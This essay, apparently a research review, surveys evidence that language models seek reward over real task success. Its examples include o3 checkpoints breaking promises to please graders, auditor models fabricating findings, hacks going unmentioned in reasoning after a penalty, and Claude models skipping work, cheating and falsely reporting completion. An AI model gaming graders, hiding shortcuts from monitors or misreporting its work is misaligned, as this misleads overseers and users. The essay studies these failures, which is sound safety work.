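A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown a gap in the opposite direction. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as striking, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It worked out that the grader's tests would fail if it admitted defeat, so it made the promise and broke it. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

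These results support both sides of the argument about steering. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing made little difference. Learning that the grader rewards honesty cut the rate to 9 per cent, lower than in the early checkpoint. A drop this large suggests that developers could redirect a model by changing its beliefs about reward. But the late checkpoint's honesty depended on a belief about the grader, and could disappear if the model lost that belief. The documents may also have caused part of the drop by making honesty more prominent in general. Both versions pushed the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level.

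### Reward hackers and a failed replication

Redwood Research had separately trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to hack their rewards on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues gave these models the test with loops and comprehensions. This training had raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, that these results match Redwood Research's impression of how deeply each model had adopted hacking.

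The larger figures come from a single stylistic choice on short tasks, so they don't measure how much a model seeks reward in general. They are still informative, because a preference for comprehensions is unrelated to cheating on tests. If gpt-oss-120b had learned only a few tricks for passing tests, there would be no reason for it to follow the grader's preference about loops more closely.

The rise during training may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model. Its developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of training on tasks whose answers a program can check. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume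 that all training of this kind produces reward seekers.

The test also can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that wants it as a means to something else, since both could show an equally large gap. The same technique might tell them apart if the invented documents described a world in which scoring highly made a model lose influence later.

How varied training is may help explain why reward seeking emerges in some runs and not in others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Mallen and Shlegeris had expected the same.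 *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which reward seeking can prevail even from a very rare start if training is varied enough. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a related idea with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its link with reproductive success. The equation accurately predicted how features inside a model changed as it trained on school maths problems. This result is stronger evidence for this way of accounting for change than for any prediction about motives.

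### Gridworlds with a hidden score

Højmark and colleagues told their models what the grader rewarded, so their study can't show what a model does when it has to learn from a flawed reward. To test that, researchers need a task with a second, accurate score that the model never receives. In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues published the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small environments built for this purpose. In some of them, the observed reward that the agent receives differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers want. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the grids into text so that language models could move around them.

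In the environment called Absent Supervisor, the agent can reach its goal by a long route or by a short one that crosses a penalty tile. The tile always lowers hidden reward, but it lowers observed reward only when a supervisor is present. With no training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 in observed reward and 13.4 in hidden reward. This gap is not clear evidence of cheating, because the prompt described neither the goal nor the penalty. The models took the short route even under supervision, when it lowered their observed reward, which a competent reward seeker would not have done.

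Apparently good behaviour was just as hard to interpret. In another environment, the agent was supposed not to avoid a tile that might switch it off. One large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored very well because it mistook the tile for an object to collect. After the tile shut it down, the model concluded that it must have picked up the object.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. Before this training, the models did badly on both scores, with no comparable gap between the two scores. The table gives approximate results in Absent Supervisor for the two largest of these models after training. The smaller model's figures come from two of its three training runs, because the third stalled. The larger model was still improving when its training stopped.

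| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 14 billion parameters | 40 | 25 | 15 |

Training therefore widened the gap, but it also raised the hidden reward. The models got better at what the designers wanted, though by less than the observed reward suggested. Çağatan and Zhao say the gap is narrower in the larger model, but it is the same for both models in these rounded figures.

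In the original design, the penalty is 30 points and the supervisor is present in half the episodes, so a model that takes the short route whenever the supervisor is absent will show an average gap of 15. If it also took the short route under supervision, it would lose an average of 15 points of observed reward, making a score of 40 very hard to reach. So the larger model had probably learned to take the long route when the supervisor was present and the short one when it was absent. A reward seeker would behave this way, but a simple habit tied to the supervisor's presence would produce the same scores.

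Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration. They think the models are competent enough to find a rewarding strategy immediately, and settle on it before discovering a safer one. The researchers tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, lengthening their memory of past moves and rewarding randomness in their choices. None of these solved the problem, and the prompt to explore only delayed it. However, when no supervisor is present, the short route earns more observed reward, so even a model that had explored every route would have a reason to take it.

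Their explanation fits the Boat Race better. The agent in this task earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. The trained models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, which earned about 22 in observed reward and almost nothing in hidden reward. A much larger Qwen model, without any training on the task, completed laps and averaged 24 in observed reward and 48 in hidden reward. Completing laps would not have lowered the trained models' observed reward, but they never tried it.

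As with the exit command, this may just be habit. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of a well-known boat that spins in circles to collect points, although the system steering it has no concept of a reward model.

### Persuading judges instead of solving the task

In the gridworlds, a program computes the reward. When people give the reward, a model can also score well by convincing them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects human judgements of a model's answers. The researchers gave people between three and ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the models' answers were correct no more often, but judges found them more convincing. The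 share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programming problems.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll (2025) later reviewed the code behind this result and concluded that serious bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to game. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence about how much ordinary human feedback teaches models to mislead, although they fit the theory that a model will learn to persuade if persuasion earns reward.

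In more recent work at Anthropic, the reward came from another model rather than a hurried person. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to audit other models by questioning them and looking for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two ways of scoring each investigation on its own. One scored how concerning the findings were, and the other gave a pass or fail on models in which the researchers had planted a hidden behaviour. The auditor gamed both, learning to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

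Rosu and Wang had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. They also had to include models with nothing to find, to keep false alarms rare. With half the training devoted to such models, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, reached an audit-quality score of 72.7, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The failure of the first two rewards matters for hard-to-check tasks because a false audit report can look much like a true one. Rosu and Wang could check reports against what they had planted, which developers cannot do when they audit a new model for unknown faults.

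### Penalties that change what a model writes

Developers can also look for cheating in a model's written reasoning, but this works less well if training discourages the model from mentioning it. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, describes an accidental experiment on this question. Google discovered that a penalty for reward hacking had mistakenly taken the model's reasoning into account in a small training run that was not part of any production model.

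According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent over the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is more likely than training in general to have caused the decline in mentions.

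If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 per cent as the signs of hacking, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The sharp fall in hacking terms therefore exaggerates how much less often the model mentioned its hacks. A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought the penalty was working, even though reading the model's reasoning would still have revealed most of the hacks.

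This can happen without the model deciding to hide anything, because training weakens whatever is penalised, and here the penalty fell partly on the model's words. The effect on steering is the same either way, since developers can't stop rewarding a trick they no longer notice. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

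Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep a model's reasoning honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce, with open models and tools, an Anthropic study of models that learned to hack their rewards. In runs with a KL penalty, the models learned to hack while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This may be because honest-sounding reasoning is closer to what the original model would have written, so the KL penalty on it is smaller.

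### Built-in flaws and ordinary training

Researchers who build a flaw into a task can measure how far the reward departs from real quality, which is usually impossible on hard-to-check work. They can also repeat the training with one thing changed, as Çağatan and Zhao did, and find out which remedies fail. But results may depend on details of the set-up. In the open reproduction of Anthropic's study, reward hacking appeared consistently across models and settings. The wider misbehaviour that Anthropic had found in its hacking models was severe on some tests but did not appear consistently. The evidence is therefore stronger that training reinforces hacks once a model finds them than that hacking makes the model misbehave in other ways.

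The o3 results are closer to ordinary practice because Højmark and colleagues examined a real training run at a leading company and had not planted a flaw in it. But the checkpoints had not received the safety training that companies normally add before release. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training would reliably remove the motive, since it might only teach a reward-seeking model that graders in certain settings reward good behaviour. They cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

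Built-in flaws are a poor guide to how often models find flaws in ordinary training, because they are usually easy to find. Çağatan and Zhao's algorithm compares four attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If a model finds a flaw once in ten attempts, about a third of these groups will contain a hack for the algorithm to reinforce. If it finds one once in ten thousand attempts, only about one group in 2,500 will. A short experiment would probably miss such a flaw, but in a training run with a million attempts, the model would find it about a hundred times.

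## What is seen when working models do tasks that are hard to check

Ordinary work has no hidden score that researchers can compare with the reward, as they can in a gridworld, so most evidence about how models handle hard-to-check tasks comes from heavy users who later discovered what had gone wrong. The fullest such account is Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). He had worked mainly with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and often left them running for long periods on difficult projects, with a planning agent assigning tasks to worker agents. The models oversold their results, skipped parts of the work and sometimes cheated without disclosing it, mostly on large tasks, tasks outside ordinary software engineering and tasks that a program could not easily check.

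In one small project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce the paper on the "reversal curse" and then try some further tests. The reversal curse is the finding that a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". He told Opus 4.5 that it was working autonomously and should be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts of the project or did less than he had asked, and didn't mention this in its report.

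The missing parts tended to be the tricky ones, where the model was more likely to fail and where nobody could see at a glance whether it had finished. The reports contained long lists of completed items, sometimes with tick marks. If a limitations section mentioned a gap at all, it usually didn't make clear that the model had skipped that part. This roughly matches the prediction in the ten-hour example of how a model will spend its time when real work adds little to the score.

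In another case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The model added no interruptions and ran no tests. The existing tests passed because they covered code that had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

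He tried to prevent this with instructions, but the model often ignored them. He then added a checklist to complete before stopping, a second model to review the work, and a rule that the first model could stop only after outputting a promise that it had finished everything. Sometimes it output the promise when the work was incomplete. When the reviewer pointed out gaps, the first model cited time limits that didn't exist. His final setup mostly prevented unfinished work, but it made the work slower and more bloated.

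### Cheating that reviewers miss

Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly unfinished than Opus 4.5 but cheated much more. Greenblatt cautions that he started giving models harder tasks at about the time Opus 4.6 came out, which may explain the difference. On some kinds of task he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. Cheating was most common when a task was very hard, had no clean scoring program and offered a shortcut close to something legitimate. For example, a model building a software exploit may sensibly simulate some parts while it works on others, but the models sometimes then presented a mostly simulated result as a full success.

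In one project, several runs worked in parallel on raising a measured score, and another model then merged their approaches. That model did not clearly tell the person running the project that one approach scored high because of blatant cheating, so he wasted time having it merge and tune the result. When he asked about cheating, the model immediately said there was some.

Reviewing models caught many such problems, particularly when he told them what kind of cheating to look for. But a reviewer occasionally accepted a misleading write-up even when it was checking for the exact trick the worker had used. The reviewers' ratings could also be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. This is the most worrying observation in the account for anyone who hopes to steer a model with another model's scores, because a developer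 who rewarded high ratings would be rewarding cheating.

Two further observations fit the theory of noisy scores. Greenblatt thinks he saw more cheating when he generated several attempts and kept the best one, which would be expected if a few attempts have hugely inflated scores. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less accurately when the agents had used periodic reviews to decide what to work on. He suspects that optimising against one reviewer partly fools similar reviewers. Neither observation comes from a controlled comparison, and large tasks that need many attempts may lead to cheating for other reasons.

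### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking". Across many kinds of work, the model tries to look as though it has done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He considers this similar to reward seeking, except that the model pursues the appearance of success on the task instead of reward. He suspects that much of the behaviour, perhaps most of it, comes from a mix of habits and motives that did well in training rather than from a single coherent aim. In the terms used here, such a model is closer to a proxy pursuer with several proxies than to a pure reward seeker. He sees no sign of deliberate sabotage and thinks the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training.

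One reader of Greenblatt's post thought he had understated the case, because all of the behaviour could come from models doing their best to produce what training would have rewarded. An employee of an AI company replied that current models follow simple habits and do not scheme or deliberately try to produce what training rewards, but accepted that the faults were more common than they had believed. Greenblatt answered that some OpenAI models, perhaps older ones, did reason about their graders fairly consistently, though not very competently.

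The account is limited evidence because it gives few counts and describes one person's work on tasks chosen to push models as far as they can go. He says people who work closely with a model on typical programming tasks should see fewer of these problems. But another user reported similar faults in more ordinary programming, saying that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke something and then claimed the failing test had been failing all along. People with complaints are more likely to comment on a post like this, so their agreement doesn't show how common the faults are. On the other hand, users can only report failures they discovered, and they will have missed some on the tasks that are hardest to check.

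### Cheating on impossible tasks

Developers can supply the counts that users lack. In one evaluation, Anthropic gives a model coding tasks that have no honest solution and counts how often it tries to cheat the tests. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites Anthropic's figure of 45 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29 per cent of samples. These figures don't rank the two models, because one measures attempts to cheat and the other measures false reports.

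*I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blog post about the document Anthropic published with that model, reproduces the results for five models. The table orders them by how much their rate of cheating fell when they were told not to cheat.

| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% | 32.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 |
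| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 17.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% | 12.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 7.5 |

Every rate is a multiple of 2.5 per cent, which would fit forty attempts per condition. If there were forty, a gap of seven or eight points between two models could easily be chance, but the drop from 45 to 12.5 per cent in Opus 4.7 is too large for that. The newer model cheated about as often by default, but telling it not to cheat worked much better. Instructions don't always help, however. According to a summary titled *Reward Hacking*, Opus 4.6 cheated on 24.0 per cent of impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, and on 31.6 per cent when told not to. For Mythos Preview, the rate fell from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent.

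These tests are easy to score because the tasks are impossible, so any apparent success must be a cheat. Apparent success on a literature review or a research plan doesn't prove cheating, which limits what the tests reveal about hard-to-check work. An instruction not to cheat also works best when it is clear to both sides what counts as cheating, and much of what Greenblatt describes is vaguer, such as relaxing a difficult requirement without saying so.

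Blatant cheating was already a familiar problem in 2025, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a report on reward hacking that Bowkis and colleagues cite as an example. At the start of that year, Greenblatt thought the field might be heading for "Hackistan", where models commit blatant hacks that people can often detect afterwards but struggle to eliminate. He now thinks "Slopolis" is more likely by the time AI fully automates AI research. In Slopolis, even very capable models produce poor work that looks good, in fields where experts have trouble agreeing on quality.

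### Newer models and the April predictions

In the same post, Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that within a year the specific faults he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models. He put the chance that they would be almost completely gone at about 45 per cent. But he thought similar faults would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, programs can't check the answer and judging the work is not much easier than doing it.

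Anthropic's later system cards report clear progress on faults that it can measure. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 have no section on impossible coding tasks, so they don't extend the table above, but they include tests closer to his complaints. In one test, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a model is given the record of a coding session that partly failed, for instance because tests did not pass or a requested feature was missing. A user then asks for a summary, sometimes adding that the model seems to have done a great job. Opus 4.8 left out the important failures 3.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.6 per cent for Mythos Preview.

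In another test, some data points are faulty and the existing code handles them badly, for example by counting a broken measurement as zero. Opus 4.5 was especially prone to reporting the resulting numbers anyway. Opus 4.8 never did, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same result for Opus 5.

These results are inconclusive for several reasons. Anthropic calls the tests "toy" evaluations and notes that they are much shorter than the sessions in which such failures are most likely. In the summary test, the model describes a session it didn't produce, so the test may miss any reluctance to admit its own failures. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that the judging models come mostly from the same family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

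Not every measure has improved with each release. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 gave a surprising number of confident answers when it was unsure. The company also reports that the later Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to say things it knew to be false.

Commercial pressure probably explains some of the progress, because customers complain about unfinished work. *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* quotes the company's launch announcement, which advertised that the model finds ways to verify its work before reporting back. One commenter on Greenblatt's post had heard from a supplier of training tasks, at least a month before the post, that Anthropic had issued new rules against some of these behaviours. The commenter also found Opus 4.7 less inclined to do only part of a job. Greenblatt doubts that commercial incentives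 alone will fix faults that customers never notice.

The deadline for his predictions is April 2027. As of December 2026, the first looks likely to come true, at least for faults as visible as an unreported test failure. The second is harder to judge because he was predicting behaviour on tasks as demanding for future models as his own were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and a fixed set of short tests becomes easier as models improve. The tests in the system cards all have a known right answer, so they provide little evidence about what he expected on the tasks that are hardest to check.

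### Four explanations for the same omission

A model that reports an unfinished job as finished may have been unable to do the work or to notice what was missing. It may have stopped trying. It may be repeating a way of writing reports that was rewarded in training, or it may be aiming for a high score and expecting that nobody will check. The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Parts left undone | Answer to a direct question | Effect of learning that the grader rewards admitting gaps |
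|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | The hardest | Does not identify the gap | Little |
| Lack of effort | The most laborious | Admits the gap | Little change in the amount of work |
| Learned habit | Those that models could skip unnoticed in training | Depends on the habit | Little until further training |
| Reward seeking | Those the grader is unlikely to check | Admits the gap if honesty scores well | The first report mentions the gap |

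Greenblatt's models usually admitted an omission as soon as he asked, which suggests that the omissions weren't simply due to a lack of ability. This evidence isn't conclusive, because his question may have drawn the model's attention to a gap it had overlooked. He also found that models sometimes take a request to look for problems as a hint that there is one. Once, a model repeatedly asked him where the problem was when there was none. A fairer test would ask a model the same question after both finished and unfinished work and compare its answers.

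The test with faulty data gives stronger evidence. In the main failure Anthropic saw, a model noticed the questionable logic and reported the numbers anyway. Anthropic therefore now regards many failures that once looked like a lack of ability as alignment failures.

Lack of effort could explain some of the evidence. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it reached the limit on how much text it could handle at once, which suggests that it had learned to stop before training cut it off. Greenblatt also reports that models seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks. But lack of effort alone would not explain why a model hides unfinished work behind a long list of achievements.

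A model that admits its failures when asked could still be seeking reward. If training rewarded each answer separately, the question starts a new episode, and the honest answer may now score best. Admissions are evidence against the idea that models hide their failures as part of a longer plan, but models don't always make them. A commenter on the post cites an example from the Opus 4.7 system card in which Mythos Preview had never started a subtask and invented technical details when the user asked why it was taking so long.

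More direct evidence that models think about graders comes mostly from unfinished versions. Early in its training, Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what a grader would check, even though nothing in the task mentioned one. Anthropic writes that this implies the model saw itself as putting "the appearance of task success over actual task success". Anthropic found no clear instances of such open reasoning in the final model. In a separate test of dangerous biological capabilities, a version without the usual safeguards faced two conflicting requirements and favoured the one that was easier to check, reasoning that the grader probably couldn't verify the other. This happened in one transcript in a sample of 780.

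A model may also take the grader into account without writing about it. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and applied it mostly to an early version of Opus 5. While auditing expenses in one task, the model noticed it was about to count a receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The tool's descriptions at that point included "the grader likely won't care", and the model's final report gave the inflated total without the note. The investigators had selected transcripts that already looked suspicious, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

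The same card also contains evidence against reward seeking. In sixteen transcripts from tests of cyber and research ability, Opus 5 found a way to score more points but declined to use it, on the grounds that this would be gaming the test or would miss its point. An intended-goal model would do this, but so would a reward seeker that expected to be caught, so these cases don't rule out reward seeking.

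Some users already act as though their models respond to the prospect of being graded. The head of an AI security company, commenting on Greenblatt's post, says much of the company's work consists of making each job resemble the model's training and giving the model the impression that someone can check everything. Even then, a model that finds no real flaw in a customer's code tends to report something trivial. If the impression of being checked does improve the work, the model may be seeking reward, or it may have a habit of taking more care when a job resembles its training.

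The method that Højmark and colleagues used on short coding tasks could distinguish reward seeking from a fixed habit of overselling. On a long project, one copy of a model could learn that the grader rewards confident reports while users want every gap in the work listed, and another copy could learn the reverse. A reward seeker would list the gaps only in the second case, while a model that oversells out of habit would hide them in both.

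## Alignment research as the hard case

AI companies hope models will do much of the research on aligning later models. Greenblatt's experience is a warning about this plan, because some alignment research is as hard to check as the tasks on which his models oversold their work. Other alignment research is much easier to grade.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it. "Number go up" fields have one clear metric, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In "normal science", people have to judge whether an experiment was worthwhile and how to interpret it, but further experiments or formal proofs can show that they were wrong. In "conceptual research", people have neither experiments nor formal proofs to check the work when they need to judge it, so they can only think and argue about it.

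Alignment research includes experimental, formal and conceptual work. One of Carlsmith's examples of work that experiments can check is a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that language models trained to write insecure code became misaligned more generally. Other researchers can repeat the training and see whether the same thing happens. The theorems about unhackable proxies rest on formal proof, and a later paper corrected the conditions of one of them. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include Nick Bostrom's 2014 argument for worrying about alignment at all, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use.

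The label "conceptual research" describes how people can test the work, not how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because people could test it with mathematics and observation. Work can also change category. Ideas about models that deceive their trainers began as theory, but researchers can now test some of those ideas.

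One reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected on the forum LessWrong that normal science also depends on conceptual progress. The reader had looked up how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and found very different figures, which somebody has to interpret. Carlsmith's definition allows for this, since interpreting the figures takes thought but a better measurement could later show that the interpretation was wrong.

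People have a poor record of settling conceptual questions, as the long disagreements in philosophy and politics show. Carlsmith points out that evaluators don't need to know the right answer, only to recognise good work well enough to get a capable model to produce it. Philosophers often agree on which work is good while disagreeing about its conclusions. He still expects conceptual work to be the hardest to grade. He is more hopeful about empirical alignment research, because model experiments run at computer speed and often need less computing power than research on making models more capable. He proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to improve the evaluation of the rest.

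### Potemkin work

A reward seeker doing conceptual research would have little reason to get it right where nobody can check. Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, calls the likely result "Potemkin work", after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Suppose developers ask a reward seeker whether a new monitoring system would catch a model that sabotages code. The most important question is whether the sabotage in the trials resembles what a real saboteur would try, and the reviewers have no good way to judge that. As with the water forecast, the reward seeker puts its effort into what they can judge. It runs thousands of trials with a kind of sabotage that is easy to simulate, and writes a polished report of the results. Once models work like this, a report that looks careful is no longer evidence that the work was careful, and developers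 will either trust it wrongly or not know what to believe.

Mallen expects research on AI capabilities to suffer less. Researchers in that field can try an idea and check whether performance rises on benchmarks that resemble real use fairly closely. If a model oversells a new training method, the next training run will probably disappoint. Carlsmith notes that developers can try again after a failed training run but may not get another chance after a flawed safety case. Sloppy models could therefore speed up AI development a great deal while doing much less for safety. Mallen thinks this could remain true even after AI has fully automated capabilities research.

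The gap between alignment research and other work may be smaller than this suggests. Carlsmith observes that models already hack their rewards on coding tasks, which are central to capabilities research, so poor grading slows that research too. Companies also want models to design products and cure diseases, so they have strong commercial reasons to learn to grade such work. He worries that they will learn too late to help with alignment, or will manage it only with models so powerful that scheming is a serious risk.

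Mallen adds a caveat that partly reverses his conclusion. Sloppy AI labour may slow AI progress, which would give people more time to do the safety research themselves. Someone who expects safety to come mainly from slower development and human work could therefore see early sloppiness as a benefit, as long as the extra time outweighs the harm that unreliable AI work does to public understanding. This benefit doesn't apply to someone who is relying on automated safety research. Mallen also suspects that the abilities a model needs for hard-to-check work would set off very rapid AI progress, so fixing the sloppiness would carry a risk.

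### How a safety assessment can go wrong without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the models seek reward. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps align the next. The agents and human researchers produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the new model and it joins the research effort.

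Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a failure in which everyone works in apparent good faith and the assessment is convincing but wrong. They set aside the more obvious possibilities that the agents sabotage the plan or that nobody finds a way to align the next model. They define scheming as the covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, so a model can hack its rewards without scheming. Their argument therefore covers many reward seekers, along with models that merely learned from flawed human judgements.

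Alignment research is a hard case because it includes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can fully specify what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognise one reliably. It is much harder to judge how much a test on a small, safe model reveals about a far more capable one. A safety assessment depends on many judgements like this, because developers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Even routine jobs require such judgements. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

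If people train agents on such tasks by approving or rejecting their work, training removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent's reports contain 50 conspicuous errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the conspicuous errors but only 10 per cent of the subtle ones. Training penalises each error they catch, so it penalises conspicuous errors nine times as often. Say the agent ends up making 5 conspicuous errors and 45 subtle ones. It now makes half as many errors, but reviewers catch only 18 per cent of them, down from 50 per cent. Uncaught errors have fallen only from 50 to 41, while caught errors have fallen from 50 to 9. A developer who judged the agent by its caught errors would greatly overestimate its improvement.

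In this example the agent makes no new subtle errors. A reward seeker might make them, because it gets more reward when it replaces a fault that reviewers would notice with one they would miss. For example, it might drop a difficult control experiment and write a plausible paragraph on why the experiment was unnecessary.

Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect errors in automated research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might reveal the purpose of a scheming test to the model being tested by naming the file "scheming_test.py". Agents also produce so much work that reviewers will feel pressure to rush. Later, agents may rely on arguments that no human can follow. They may also invent their own measures of alignment, and any flaw in such a measure will spread to all the research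 that optimises it.

### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming. Together, the papers are very reassuring if they are independent, but they might all rely on the same false theory of how models behave.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Start with even odds that the model is scheming. Suppose a model that isn't scheming passes every test, while a scheming one passes each test half the time, and that the model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is false, and that a scheming model would then pass all ten tests. The probability of scheming becomes

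(0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.1) / (1 + 0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 0.09.

That is more than ninety times the first figure. Further papers hardly help if their tests rely on the same theory, because no number of such tests can bring the probability below 9 per cent. Getting it lower requires work that doesn't depend on the theory.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, and agents that learned from the same reward model inherit its biases. Some connections are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique, but others may go unnoticed until they cause problems.

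Science has usually recovered from shared mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, and gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory. Fields in which hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology, correct themselves less well. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this process when the stakes are highest, because an optimistic mistake could lead developers to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

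The argument is mostly a prediction. Its examples of errors in research done by current AIs are ones that people found, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They don't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research of similar difficulty. The reasoning about approval is sound, but how much it matters depends on how many subtle errors the agents make to begin with.

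### Nine agents and a single score

Trials of automated alignment research have so far avoided these problems by choosing work that a program can score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a trial at Anthropic in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem a weak model has to teach a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

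The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. In the main task, they had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct answers − weak model).

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student could reach 80 per cent with correct answers, a student that reaches 75 per cent has a PGR of 0.75.

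Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. In the example above, those scores correspond to 64.6 and 79.4 per cent. The run cost about 18,000 dollars.

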